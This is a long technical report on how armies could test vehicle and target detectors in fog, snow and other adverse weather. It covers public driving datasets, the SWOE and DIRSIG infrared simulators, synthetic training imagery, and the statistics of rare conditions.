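The most encouraging result for armies may be that the combined system lost only about two points in dense fog, although the team trained it only in clear weather and tested it in different regions. A good mix of sensors can apparently make up for some weather missing from the training data. The 1,000 frames may come from only a few banks of fog, so this finding is less certain than their number suggests.

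Other researchers have deliberately balanced their data. *ICM* (2026) describes ACDC, a set of 4,006 street images divided evenly among night, fog, rain and snow. The even split gives a model equal training in each condition, but it doesn't indicate how often drivers encounter them.

| Collection | Design | Driving | Labeled objects in bad weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADC | Short drives on three winter days | 20 km | 7,000 frames |
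| Boreas | Mainly one route, for a year | 350 km | None |
| Seeing Through Fog | Two long trips through four countries | 10,000 km | About 6,000 frames, plus 1,500 from the chamber |

### What armies could copy

The repeated route is probably the easiest part to adopt. Test centers already have surveyed courses, and a crew could drive a camera vehicle around one every week, past targets that staff move between drives. After a year, the center would have 52 recordings of the same ground in different seasons and weather. This would cost far less than sending a team across the country for each season. But the recordings would come from one environment, and the Toronto results are a reason not to trust a method just because it works well on one familiar route.

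Armies could also adopt logging by condition with little change. They could add official weather warnings to the log, as *LIORNet* (2026) did when it recorded snowfall in South Korea, Sweden and Denmark. Its data ranges from ordinary snow to snowfall under heavy-snow warnings. A commander who knows that a detector did poorly under such warnings can use the forecast to decide whether to rely on the detector.

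Design domains fit military practice too, since manuals already state limits for vehicles and weapons. The limit has to be something a crew can observe or the vehicle can measure. "Don't rely on this detector in poor visibility" leaves too much to judgment, while "confirm every report by eye if you can't see the 500-meter marker" is easy to follow on a range. Armies could also release a detector in stages. It might first run without showing its results while soldiers search for targets themselves, then suggest targets for them to check, and only later direct an uncrewed vehicle.

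Collecting data from a whole fleet would take more organization but could produce a great deal. If an army fitted recorders to 200 trucks at a northern base and each drove ten miles a week through a 20-week winter, they would record 40,000 miles, comparable to Waymo's snow driving. Most of the data would show the same roads around the base and few enemy vehicles, but collecting it would still be a cheap way to find out how often a detector raises false alarms in snow.

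### Where the precedent fails

Burnett and colleagues noted that most self-driving cars rely on detailed maps to find their position and interpret what they see. A company can make these maps by having people drive every street first, but an army can't do that in enemy territory, and shelling or snowdrifts could make an older map wrong. In RACER, DARPA banned maps from earlier runs for much the same reason.

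Robotaxi companies can also suspend service, as Waymo did in the Bay Area, leaving passengers to travel another way or stay at home. A military unit may have to move in a storm, or may choose to because bad weather can ground the enemy's drones. It therefore needs to know how a system performs outside its intended conditions, whereas a company can park its cars without testing them in those conditions. If the system fails, the driver of a crewed vehicle can take over, but a robot far ahead of its unit may have nobody to do so.

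The difference in mileage is just as large. Waymo's 100 million driverless miles are about 400,000 times the 246 miles that RACER vehicles covered in their best-documented experiment. A company that drives this much meets many uncommon events in normal operation, and passengers' fares help pay for the data. Armies drive far less in peacetime, and little of that driving resembles combat, so they will see fewer rare failures before a war.

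Finally, no one recorded in these datasets is trying to avoid detection. Civilian drivers keep to their lanes and use their lights, and about 69 percent of the labeled car boxes in CADC mark parked cars. Military drivers may turn off their lights, leave the road and cover the vehicle with a net when they stop. If headlights helped the camera find cars in the European fog, its score could be much lower against a blacked-out convoy. Testers could measure this by driving the same trucks through the same fog with their lights on and then off.

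## Checking simulated scenes against imagery from the field

Waymo simulates rare snowfalls rather than waiting for them, and armies have even more reason to do so because they drive far less. In infrared scene simulation, software calculates the image that a thermal camera would record. Engineers can place a simulated tank in a desert at any hour and know its exact position. But a detector's score on simulated images is useful only if the detector would behave the same way on real ones, and testers need field imagery to check this.

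### How software makes an infrared image

Engineers first build the scene's geometry by covering an elevation map with materials such as grass and sand, then adding trees and vehicles made of small triangles. The Smart Weapons Operability Enhancement program (SWOE), a Pentagon effort of the early 1990s, typically used 3,000 to 20,000 triangles for each tree or vehicle, according to Welsh (1992), in *Joint Test and Evaluation Program Test Design*. Copying a real scene requires a survey crew to record the shape of the ground, what covers it, and each vehicle's position and heading.

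The software then calculates the temperature of every surface. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* gives the heat balance, which in slightly different notation is:

C ρ h × dT/dt = Q_internal + Q_sun + Q_surroundings + Q_air

On the left, dT/dt is how fast the temperature changes. C is the material's specific heat, ρ its density and h the depth that heat penetrates, so their product is the heat needed to warm one square meter of surface by one degree. The terms on the right are the heat flows from an engine or other internal source, the sun, the surroundings and the air. A flow is negative when the surface loses heat.

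If a steel plate 10 millimeters thick gains a net 200 watts per square meter, it begins to warm at about 19°C an hour. A plate twice as thick warms half as fast. Because surfaces store heat, their temperature at dusk depends on the whole day's weather, so the software has to simulate the hours before the image was taken. For this, the field team needs a record of the sun, cloud, wind and rain during those hours, and of when each engine ran.

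At 27°C, warming a surface by one degree raises the infrared radiation it emits by about 4 percent at a wavelength of 4 micrometers and 1.6 percent at 10. Real materials emit a fraction of the theoretical maximum, called their emissivity. An opaque material with an emissivity of 0.90 also reflects 10 percent of the radiation that reaches it from the sun, sky and ground. If engineers assume an emissivity of 0.95 for paint whose true value is 0.90, a simulated vehicle under a cold, clear sky could look up to about 3°C too warm at 10 micrometers. Dust and wear change emissivity, so engineers should measure it on vehicles in the field as well as on clean samples.

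The air absorbs part of this radiation on its way to the camera and adds some of its own. The software calculates both effects from the humidity, temperature and haze along the path. Finally, it adds the camera's blur, electronic response and noise, which engineers measure by pointing the actual camera at reference sources of known temperature.

SWOE used more than a hundred inputs, but its field teams had to measure only about a tenth of them:

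| Input | Rule for field teams |
| --- | --- |
| Air pressure, temperature, humidity, wind speed and direction, rate and type of precipitation | Must measure |
| Amount and type of low cloud | Must measure |
| Type of topsoil | Must measure |
| Height and cover of grass, thickness of the top soil layer | Measure if possible |
| Soil's heat capacity, conductivity, reflectance and emissivity | Use built-in values |
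| State of the vegetation | Use built-in values |

The simulator used built-in values for typical soil because soil properties are hard to measure outdoors. But heat capacity and conductivity help determine how fast the ground cools in the evening, and therefore when a vehicle becomes hard to distinguish from it. Small differences from typical soil matter most at those times.

### Calibration and validation

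Engineers calibrate a simulator by adjusting it until its output matches field measurements. They validate it by comparing its output with field measurements that they didn't use for calibration. If they use the same images for both, a close match shows only that they calibrated the simulator well.

Suppose a simulated tank hull is 4°C too cold at noon. Engineers could make its paint absorb more sunlight or weaken the cooling effect of the wind. Either change might produce a perfect match at noon, so noon images can't show which correction is right. Images from the following night could, because the paint absorbs no sunlight after dark, while the weaker heat exchange with the air still affects the hull. Images from a windier day could also show which is right.

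As with detectors, alternate frames from one video are too alike to count as separate data. The two sets should come from different days, or from different sites if the army wants to use the simulator somewhere new.

### Target contrast and crossover

Engineers need a number to compare real and simulated targets. One measure of thermal contrast is:

ΔT_RSS = √((μ_T − μ_B)² + σ_T²)

Here μ_T is the target's mean temperature, μ_B is the mean temperature of the background, and σ_T is the standard deviation of temperature over the target. RSS stands for "root sum of squares". If a truck is on average 2 K warmer than the sand, and its temperature has a spread of 1.5 K, ΔT_RSS is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5 K. (A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1°C.)

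At thermal crossover, when the two means are equal, the first term is zero and 1.5 K remains. A simple difference of means would give zero contrast, even though a hot exhaust and a cool fender can still reveal a truck whose average temperature matches the sand.

Matching this number doesn't show that a detector will respond to both images in the same way. A truck with a mean difference of zero and a spread of 2.5 K also scores 2.5 K, though it looks quite different. Randomly rearranging the pixels within the truck's outline would leave ΔT_RSS unchanged but erase the wheels and windows that a detector might use. The formula also omits the target's size, the blur and the texture of the background. A simulated truck on smooth sand could be far easier to find than a real one among warm rocks.

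A more direct check is to run the same detector on matching pairs of real and simulated images. Even then, equal scores can mislead, as in this invented result for 100 pairs:

| | Found in simulated image | Missed in simulated image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found in real image | 64 | 16 |
| Missed in real image | 16 | 4 |

The detector finds 80 percent of the trucks in both the simulated and the real images. But it gives the same result on only 68 of the 100 pairs, the number we would expect if its success on a simulated image were unrelated to its success on the matching real one. The simulator therefore reproduces the average detection rate but doesn't help predict which trucks the detector will miss, which is what a tester most wants to know.

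Researchers have for some time judged simulated images by how well they serve their intended use. *Validation and acceptance of synthetic infrared imagery* (2004) examined whether simulated infrared images of the sea were good enough for developing and testing automatic detectors. *Comparison of ID performance using real and synthetic imagery* describes how the Army's night-vision laboratory showed trained observers real and simulated thermal images and asked them to identify the targets. Testing human observers is appropriate for a sight that a soldier looks through, but not for an automatic detector.

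### How close one simulator came

In the early 1990s, researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology checked their simulator, DIRSIG, against images of a campus parking lot. They filmed the lot every hour for 24 hours, with a weather station in the scene and temperature sensors on 12 objects. *Validation of contrast and phenomenology* (Mason, Schott and colleagues, 1994) reports typical errors as low as 1.8°C for the objects' actual temperatures. For apparent temperature, which is what a camera measures, the errors were 5°C in the long-wave band and 6°C in the mid-wave band. Most of the error therefore probably came from steps after the heat-balance calculation, such as modeling reflection and the atmosphere.

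The simulator did better at ranking the objects from darkest to brightest, and at most times of day its order nearly matched the real one. This is encouraging for detection, which depends more on contrast than on absolute temperature. The ranking is least dependable around crossover, when objects are almost equally warm and a small error can reverse their order.

An earlier thesis, *Validation of DIRSIG, an infrared synthetic scene generation model*, compared expected and observed errors in the radiation reaching the camera. The known uncertainties in the inputs should have produced an average error of 1.58 watts per square meter per steradian (a unit of solid angle). The measured error was nearly twice that, at 2.98, or 14 percent, so the known uncertainties did not fully explain it. According to RIT, the team had not measured the scene's geometry well enough, and the thermal model lacked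 information about the surroundings.

The researchers corrected the geometry, mainly the angles at which objects faced the sun, and repeated the comparison in 1995. They found that geometry was still critical, especially at sunrise and sunset. Thermal crossover between vehicles and the ground is also common at those times, so a field team that wants to simulate it has to survey its targets' headings carefully.

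### The Smart Weapons program

SWOE was a larger attempt to validate a simulator, with a planned budget of about $34 million over three years. Its managers wanted simulated scenes for developing and testing weapons that find their own targets. *The Smart Weapons Operability Enhancement (SWOE) Program* (Hardaway, 1994) describes early scenes of Hünfeld in Germany and Fort Hunter Liggett in California. The program then planned four field tests in which teams would record real infrared images along with weather and ground conditions, simulate the same scenes, and compare the two.

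The planners chose Grayling, Michigan, to represent Europe and Yuma to represent southwest Asia. They preferred thorough work at two sites to brief visits to many. They timed most of the tests for changes of season, when leaves fall, ground freezes or the desert blooms, because they expected these changes to cause false alarms. Few of the field collections described earlier sampled a site so deliberately.

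The first test ran at Grayling from September 15 to October 30, 1992. *Analysis of Thermal Imagery Collected at Grayling 1* (Rivera, 1994) describes two thermal cameras, one mid-wave and one long-wave, aimed from about 150 meters away at an oak, some evergreens, grass and a sandy vehicle track. The team planned 107 two-hour sessions and recorded ten frames, one per second, every five minutes. It picked one frame at random from each session, which kept near-duplicates out of the main analysis.

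Conditions were varied for a single site in one autumn. About half the sessions took place at night, and 14 percent in temperatures below freezing. The oak's leaves turned red, fog came and went, and snow fell in mid-October.

The team had to check its cameras before anyone could judge a simulated image. The team pointed them at four reference sources before and after each session and accepted readings within 3°C of the true temperature. The long-wave camera met this limit in 99 percent of checks. The mid-wave camera needed a correction for its first two weeks. After further checks for noise and exposure, the team kept 83 percent of the long-wave data and 79 percent of the mid-wave data.

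A tolerance of 3°C is large for such a uniform scene. The standard deviation of temperature was at most 1°C in 80 percent of the long-wave images. If a simulated patch of grass differs from the real image by 2°C, the error may come from the camera rather than the simulator. However, an error that shifts the whole image equally has little effect on contrast. The spread of temperature within each feature also agreed to within 0.5°C with measurements from a second Army laboratory's cameras.

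The team also found that the scene usually didn't change during ten seconds of recording, but on one partly cloudy day it changed significantly. SWOE's field teams were to sample most weather variables once a minute and average the readings over 15 minutes, so the simulator could not have reproduced the effect of a cloud passing at a particular second.

Further tests took place at Yuma from March 15 to April 30, 1993 (Rivera, 1994, *Analysis of Thermal Imagery Collected at Yuma I, Yuma, Arizona*), and again at Grayling in 1994. The program was designed around seasonal change, and its planners had wanted the spring test at Grayling to run until mid-May so that the cameras would record the trees coming into leaf. According to *Grayling II Site Characterization and Data Summary* (1994), the test ran from March 4 to April 15, when the oaks would normally still be bare, so it probably missed that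 change.

To compare the scenes, Bleiweiss, Rollins and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of real infrared scenes acquired for SWOE JT&E*, measured texture, clutter and the spread of brightness, treating broad areas such as grass separately from discrete objects such as trees. SWOE's analysts did not subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, because a simulated oak has its leaves in different places from the real one and most pixels would disagree even if the simulation were excellent.

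Koenig, Welsh and Wilson (1995), in *Smart weapons operability enhancement synthetic scene generation process*, report that the process was comprehensively validated at both sites and in both infrared bands. This finding is of limited help to a detector developer without the size of the remaining differences between real and simulated scenes, or a detector's scores on both. SWOE's lasting contribution is probably its method, which combined random sampling, checked cameras, and real and simulated scenes matched for weather.

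### Training on simulated vehicles

Later researchers tested whether a network trained on simulated vehicles could recognize real ones, instead of comparing simulated and real images. Several took their real images from the night-vision laboratory's database of vehicles driving in circles in the desert.

d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, made three sets of training images with the simulation software OKTAL-SE. The first used crude heat patterns, with flat, uniform hot spots. The second calculated how heat spreads across each surface. The third used the same scenes as the second, but its creators had recalibrated the vehicles with real infrared images and temperature measurements. The researchers trained a small network on each set and tested it on 40,000 real images, already cropped around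 the vehicle.

The gains below are relative to the same network trained on the first set. Identification means naming the exact vehicle, and recognition means choosing the right category, such as tank or truck:

| Training images | Gain in identification | Gain in recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second set, better heat model | 6.20% | 10.62% |
| Third set, recalibrated with field data | 14.67% | 17.98% |

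The first and second sets are hard to compare because the second also added two types of truck. One of them appears in the real test images, and a network trained on the first set could not identify it. The second and third sets are easier to compare because they have the same scenes and vehicles. Moving to the third set added about 8 points to the identification gain, so real measurements of the vehicles seem to have helped considerably.

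d'Acremont and colleagues give no absolute scores on the real images, so we can't tell whether the best network was right half the time or nearly always. They also don't say whether the images used for recalibration were separate from the test videos. If they weren't, part of the gain came from fitting the simulator to the test videos.

The night-vision laboratory tried a similar approach with DIRSIG. *Neural net algorithm for target ID trained on simulated data* (Howell, Manser and Olson, 2018) describes how the laboratory used detailed virtual terrain and targets to train a network that then classified real targets. The aim was to reduce the cost and risk of live collections.

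Mital and colleagues left some viewing angles out of their real training images and filled them in with simulated ones. Adding 9,000 simulated images from those angles raised their detector's mAP from 90.0 to 94.6 percent. They built the images in Unity, a video game engine, using vehicle models from the internet and heat patterns set by hand.

They then looked for the causes of the remaining errors. For each kind of mistake, they covered random parts of the image many times to see which parts had influenced the detector, and edited the simulated vehicles accordingly:

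| Edit | Effect on realism | mAP afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | — | 94.6% |
| Made a sport utility vehicle's bodywork less shiny | More realistic | 95.7% |
| Darkened the hot engine panel of an antiaircraft vehicle | Less realistic | 95.7% |
| Both | Mixed | 96.1% |

The first edit reduced the number of times the detector mistook the sport utility vehicle for an armored carrier from 57 to 24. The second edit worked because the detector had been relying on a bright spot that appeared on both the antiaircraft vehicle and the armored carrier. Mital and colleagues seem to have chosen the edits by studying errors on the images they later used for scoring, so the last 1.5 points may be an overestimate. Testing on new real images would show whether they are.

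The darkened engine shows why simulated images need different standards for training and for testing. Inaccuracies in a training image can be useful, and a test on real images will show whether they helped. A simulated test image has no such check. If engineers darkened the engine in a test scene, they would measure how the detector performs on a vehicle that doesn't exist.

### Images from generative models

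Developers can now also produce training images without calculating heat flow. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024) trained detectors to find tanks in visible-light drone photographs, adding either 1,254 images from a game engine or 810 from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, to 508 real training images. Both additions improved performance by roughly 10 percent. With real and synthetic images mixed during training, the two detectors scored 0.700 and 0.719 mean average precision (mAP) on 183 real photographs. Training on synthetic images first and then real ones worked almost as well, while the reverse order brought no significant improvement.

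The researchers removed the worst generated pictures but kept some tanks that had no main gun. They wrote descriptions to generate tanks in deserts, autumn forests and jungle rivers, yet most of the real photographs came from the war in Ukraine. The test therefore supports using generated images for that war, but it can't show whether the generated jungle scenes are realistic enough to help.

Thermal images pose a further problem because a color photograph of a parked truck looks the same whether its engine is cold or has just stopped. A model that converts color images to infrared therefore lacks the information to show the engine's heat reliably. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) tests this approach fairly, using two datasets on which the conversion models were not trained. The researchers converted color images from these datasets,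 added the results to a detector's training data, and tested the detector on real infrared images from the same two datasets. They note that conversion models often perform poorly with new sensors, places and viewpoints, which are the cases where an army would most need them.

A landmine study from November 2026, *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, has a design that other testers could copy. Its researchers trained two detectors on 16 different mixtures of real and synthetic images and scored all 32 resulting models on the same 1,320 real images. Some of the training sets were equal in size but ranged from entirely real to entirely synthetic, which separates the effect of replacing real images from the effect of having more images. The researchers also broke down the scores by environmental condition and drone altitude. They acknowledge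 that their thermal images come from a simplified model rather than a full calculation of heat flow.

*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) extends the approach to flying targets and cites recent work on diffusion models for individual classes of military object. These methods are cheaper than building a SWOE scene and will probably keep improving. But a generative model learns what snow or jungle looks like from existing images, so it too requires that someone has already recorded those environments.

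### Simulating places without field data

Engineers are extrapolating when they use a simulator outside the conditions in which they checked it. Armies most want simulation for places they can't visit and weather they seldom meet, which are also the conditions with the least field imagery to check it against.

French researchers modeled real sites abroad from satellite products and photographs. According to *High realistic infrared terrestrial scene modeling for intelligence function assessment*, they applied the same process to a site in France and compared the results with images from a helicopter. This is a reasonable check of the process, but it can't reveal errors in the modeled properties of foreign soil or of local building materials that the French site lacks.

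RIT had the same difficulty when it simulated a minefield at Yuma. The real images were months old when its researchers began, and the original team had made few ground measurements. The simulated scene varied over the day much as the real one did, but the researchers concluded that scenes without ground data are difficult to simulate. An army preparing for an inaccessible desert might not even have real images for comparison.

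The U.S. Army has also tried to validate a simulator across climates. In *GEOTACS*, Eslinger, Hines and colleagues report checks in several climate zones that together cover more than 75 percent of Earth's land. For the highland zone, the team recorded a site at 3,430 meters in a Colorado forest in September 2011, reproduced it in detail, and found good agreement in the infrared. The 75 percent is the area of the zones, not the share of conditions the team sampled. Data from one site in one September is weak evidence that the simulator would be accurate for the same slope under winter snow, or for the Andes.

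Such extrapolation is arguably safer for a simulator than for a trained detector, because the simulator relies on physics. The heat balance holds in Siberia as it does in Michigan, and a model that works at 20°C should work at 25°C. But a simulator can fail if it omits processes that didn't matter where engineers checked it. For example, melting snow absorbs heat while staying at 0°C. A simulator without melting could match dry ground perfectly and still make a thawing field far too warm, and so get the contrast of every vehicle parked there wrong.

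Even SWOE had little data on falling snow, which occurred in only five of the 107 sessions at Grayling, all within five days. If a simulator had matched all five real scenes, its true failure rate in falling snow could still have been as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure assumes the five scenes were independent, which is generous because they came from the same site and cold spell.

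Engineers can measure how well a simulator extrapolates by holding out a site, as researchers do with trained models. They could calibrate the simulator on the Yuma data, predict the Grayling scenes from the weather records alone, and only then compare the predictions with the real images. The errors at Grayling would be a better guide to the simulator's accuracy at a third site than any match at Yuma.

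A simulator can also help a team decide what field data to collect. SWOE's planners intended to use simulated scenes to estimate how much conditions vary, and then to design their field tests around the results. A team could also run the simulator with several calibrations that all fit the existing data. If the calibrations predict nearly the same contrast for a truck on a clear January night but differ by 5°C during a thaw, another clear night would add little, and the team should try to record a thaw instead.

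## Conditions that no campaign can schedule

SWOE's teams recorded little falling snow at Grayling because little fell while their cameras were running. Falling snow is an unschedulable condition, meaning a state of weather, ground or light that testers cannot produce or reserve for a given date. Some of these conditions pass within minutes or days. Others require several uncommon things to coincide, occur once in decades, or would be dangerous or illegal to create. The remedy largely depends on why the condition can't be scheduled, since a team can wait at a test range for fog but not for a burned town.

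### Brief weather and short seasons

The US Army Test and Evaluation Command's *High- and Low-Temperature Tests of Vehicles* (1979) calls for chamber tests at −18, −33, −46 and −51°C, but tests of driving in snow "must await opportune snowstorms". The Army had a cold room with snowmaking equipment, but only for stationary vehicles. The procedure also calls for an outdoor test below freezing, preferably before the chamber tests. If the weather turns cold only afterward, crews still run a shortened version.

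Hail is much briefer. Cheyenne, Wyoming, averages more than nine hailstorms a year, the most in the area that the Department of Defense's climatic handbook treats as the world's worst for hail. But hail from a single storm cell may last only 10 to 15 minutes at one site, so a camera running in Cheyenne all year might record about two hours of it.

Ice fog and whiteout can last longer, but a team waiting for one may have to wait through weather that suits the other. A whiteout usually needs an overcast sky, whereas the deep cold in which natural ice fog forms usually comes under clear, calm skies.

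Seasonal changes come every year, but not on fixed dates. SWOE's second spring test at Grayling ended in mid-April, probably before the oaks came into leaf. The ground in tundra and subarctic regions typically freezes and thaws with the seasons, while milder continental regions can thaw repeatedly in one winter, according to the US Army Developmental Test Command's *Cold Regions Environmental Considerations* (2009). A team that needs images of melting snow would therefore get more chances in Michigan than at Fort Greely, although the vegetation would be different.

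Testing can also destroy the condition being tested. Where the top layer of permafrost has thawed, one or two passes by a vehicle can turn the soil into slippery mud. Fresh snow keeps the tracks of the first vehicle to cross it. Testers may therefore get only one run on each patch of untouched ground, and they should decide beforehand which model version to use for it.

### How long a team would wait for fog

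The Army's 2008 draft regulation gives tundra an average of 32 days a year with fog, ice fog or whiteout. If such days were independent and evenly spread over the year, the probability that a 14-day campaign would meet none is:

(1 − 32/365)^14 = 0.28

To bring this below 5 percent, the team would have to stay 33 days.

Weather is seasonal, so suppose all 32 days fall within a 120-day season. A 14-day visit during that season would have a 1 percent chance of missing all of them, while a visit outside it would always miss them. A team that chose its dates without regard to the season would miss them about 68 percent of the time. Seasonal clustering therefore improves the chances of a team that knows when the season is and is free to travel then, but reduces the chances of other teams.

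Weather also persists from day to day. Suppose the 32 days come in eight spells averaging four days each. The season then has 88 clear days, of which eight lead into fog, so a clear day has a 10/11 chance of being followed by another. The probability that a 14-day visit in season meets no fog is the chance that the first day is clear, multiplied by the chance that the next 13 are too:

(88/120) × (10/11)^13 = 0.21

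| Assumption | Chance that a 14-day visit meets no fog |
| --- | --- |
| Independent days, spread over the year | 28% |
| Independent days, visit in a 120-day season | 1% |
| Four-day spells, visit in the same season | 21% |
| Visit outside the season | 100% |

The season and the spells are invented, and the true pattern differs from site to site. A planner could replace them with hourly records from the nearest weather station, which would also show how much of the 32 days is useful. The 32 days combine three kinds of weather. If only eight of them brought ice fog, a winter visit would miss it 38 percent of the time, even if the foggy days did not cluster in spells. A day may count as foggy even when the fog lifts soon after dawn.

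### Rare combinations

A patient team will eventually meet fog, but fog with rain, in poor light, on a road with several trucks is much harder to find. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoided the wait by editing clear street photographs from the KITTI dataset. They added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from none to full strength. Three factors together give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 settings, and they allowed 4,201 combinations in all.

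They ran three detectors on the same edited scenes and required an F1 of at least 0.65 for vehicles:

| Detector | F1, clear | F1, half-strength fog and lowest light | Settings passed, of 4,201 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s was the best detector in clear weather and passed the most settings overall, but it was the only one to fail in this combination of fog and darkness. One detector's limits also do not reliably predict another's. When Li and colleagues used one detector's results to predict whether another would pass, they were wrong 34.5 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent when they used the same sampling plan and the detector's own results.

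Testing every setting is slow even on a computer, so the researchers wrote software that chooses each new test by how much uncertainty it should remove. For combinations of three factors, it needed 69 tests on average instead of 729. In 188 of 190 trials, the resulting map of passes and failures met the accuracy target. In the other two, which had only 6 and 13 failing settings, it missed one each time, which is worrying for anyone looking for rare failures.

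They also predicted a detector's limits in new views along a known drive. The predictions were right for 78 percent of weather settings before any local test and for 82 percent after four tests. Even then, the predictions wrongly counted 16 percent of the settings in which the detector failed as safe. Whether the predicted limits hold in natural weather on a new route is still unknown. A field team could still use such a map to decide what to watch for. If edited images suggest that a detector fails in moderate fog at dusk, the crew should have its targets in place whenever evening fog is forecast.

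### Extremes that come once in decades

The handbook's 1-percent values describe a bad month in an ordinary year. For rarer events, the Department of Defense gives long-term extremes, which are values expected at least once, for up to about three hours, in 10, 30 or 60 years of exposure in the most severe area:

| Factor | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High temperature | 53°C | 54°C | 55°C |
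| Low temperature | −65°C | −67°C | −69°C |
| Hailstone diameter | 70 mm | 80 mm | 90 mm |

Waiting for these conditions to occur is impractical. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 35 percent chance that it won't happen in ten years. Even at the worst location, a one-year campaign would have only about a 3 percent chance of encountering a 30-year extreme.

The values are estimates from limited records. The heat figures come from 57 years of measurements in Death Valley, which the handbook treats as representative of the Sahara. The cold figures come from 16 years at one Siberian station, and the 60-year value is colder than the lowest temperature on record outside Antarctica. The handbook dates from 1997, and as the climate warms, a 30-year heat extreme should come more often and a 30-year cold extreme less often, so a planner should check the values against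 recent station records.

Engineers can still test hardware to these extremes because a single physical quantity causes most of the damage. They can heat a chamber to 55°C for three hours instead of waiting 60 years for that heat to occur outdoors. A vehicle's roof bends the same way under sand as under snow, so the US Army Test and Evaluation Command tests for snow load by piling sandbags on the vehicle until the load reaches 960 pascals, or about 98 kilograms per square meter.

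Sandbags can reproduce the weight of snow but not its appearance to a camera. No single number describes how a valley looks after its heaviest snowfall in 30 years, when snow has buried the fences and covered the trucks, and no test chamber is large enough to hold such a scene. The handbook gives no long-term extremes for blowing snow or dust and has no entry for fog, although these matter more to a camera than two more degrees of heat. Simulation can produce such scenes, but nobody has field images to check them against.

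### What safety, law and peace rule out

Some conditions that are common in war are hard or impossible to reproduce in a test. An army can't burn down a town to collect images of the ruins, and it can't send a driverless truck into a flooded street without risking the truck and perhaps a bystander. Jamming, as in the Alaskan drone trial, needs approval from several agencies. Testers can imitate parts of these scenes with wrecked vehicles, smoke generators or a flooded field, but the results are more predictable than real scenes because the testers place the wrecks themselves and know how deep the water is.

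Safety rules also keep failures out of the data. Kang and Seo (2026) point out in *CUSP* that recordings of off-road robots contain many human takeovers but few accidents, because the safety operator's job is to prevent them. A rollover can also end a field campaign. Developers can learn from these recordings what looked dangerous to the operator, but usually not what would have happened without the takeover.

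An enemy's concealment can be unavailable for testing because the enemy has not invented it yet. Before the war in Ukraine, no tester would have thought to cover a tank with a metal shed, as on the "turtle tanks" used there. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that a detector may confidently label an object outside its list of classes as something on the list, or may ignore it. A crew could probably cope with a turtle tank labeled as a truck, but one that never appears on the display is much more dangerous.

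### What thirty clean encounters prove

Suppose a team has waited long enough to meet fog several times, and the detector has worked every time. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, because it overstates the limit for smaller samples. For a sample of ten, the rule gives 30 percent, while the exact formula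 gives 26.

If a detector works in all 30 of its encounters with fog, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A single failure among the 30 would raise that limit to about 15 percent. To show that the detector fails in fewer than 1 percent of encounters, a team would need about 300 encounters without a failure.

The encounters have to be independent, so a thousand frames from one fog bank count as little more than one encounter. Public test sets are also small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a collection of real foggy road scenes, has only 101 images. Even if every image were independent, a detector that made no mistakes on them could still fail in almost 3 percent of such scenes.

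In the invented tundra season, a team would encounter an average of 1.1 fog spells per two-week visit, so it would need about 27 visits to reach 30 encounters. If the team made one visit a year, the detector would be obsolete long before the work was finished.

### Catching the weather or imitating it

A longer stay is the simplest remedy. In the same hypothetical season, staying 30 days instead of 14 would cut the chance of missing fog from 21 percent to 5 percent. It would also roughly double the cost of the crew and the range, and nearly three-quarters of the days would be clear. The team could use the clear days for other tests, as the Stryker's testers did on mild days in Alaska, provided those days don't dominate the overall score.

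Keeping a team on call avoids paying people to wait, but the team has to arrive in time. If a foggy day has a three-in-four chance of being followed by another, only 56 percent of foggy spells last more than two days. A team that set out when the fog appeared and took two days to arrive would miss the other 44 percent. Good forecasts would help. Leaving cameras and target vehicles at the site would also help, because only a few people would have to travel, but the equipment could not be used elsewhere that season.

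Testers who need snow in July can go to New Zealand or the southern Andes. This shortens the longest wait for winter from most of a year to a few months. But the Southern Hemisphere has no equivalent of the northern conifer forests, so these sites are better for testing sensors on open or mountainous snow than for testing a detector meant for Alaska or Finland. Shipping military sensors abroad also requires permits and takes time.

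Permanent recording stations are probably the best way to capture brief weather, because they record continuously and don't depend on a forecast. The Master Environmental Reference Sites that McDonald and colleagues proposed could serve this purpose. The candidates included Fort Greely, Schofield Barracks in Hawaii and Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia. The Virginia site would be especially useful, since it has the humid temperate climate that the three extreme-climate centers lack.

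The proposal concerned soil and weather, so someone would have to add cameras and targets. This needn't be expensive. A thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, saving one frame a minute, would fill about 345 gigabytes of storage a year. Staff could park a few surplus vehicles in view, move them every week, and switch to continuous video when visibility fell. With eight fog spells a year, the station would record 30 in just under four years. The images would all show the same background, though, so a good result would be evidence about fog at that site more than about fog in general. Staff would also have to keep the camera's window clear without removing the frost that testers want to study.

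Chambers and artificial weather work best for conditions that are mainly in the air. Ryerson and colleagues suggest laboratory exposure when a short field test is likely to miss the extremes, but they warn that laboratory tests don't always exist for ground conditions such as mud, surface water and snow cover. Fog chambers can produce a chosen visibility on demand, but their results don't always match road results.

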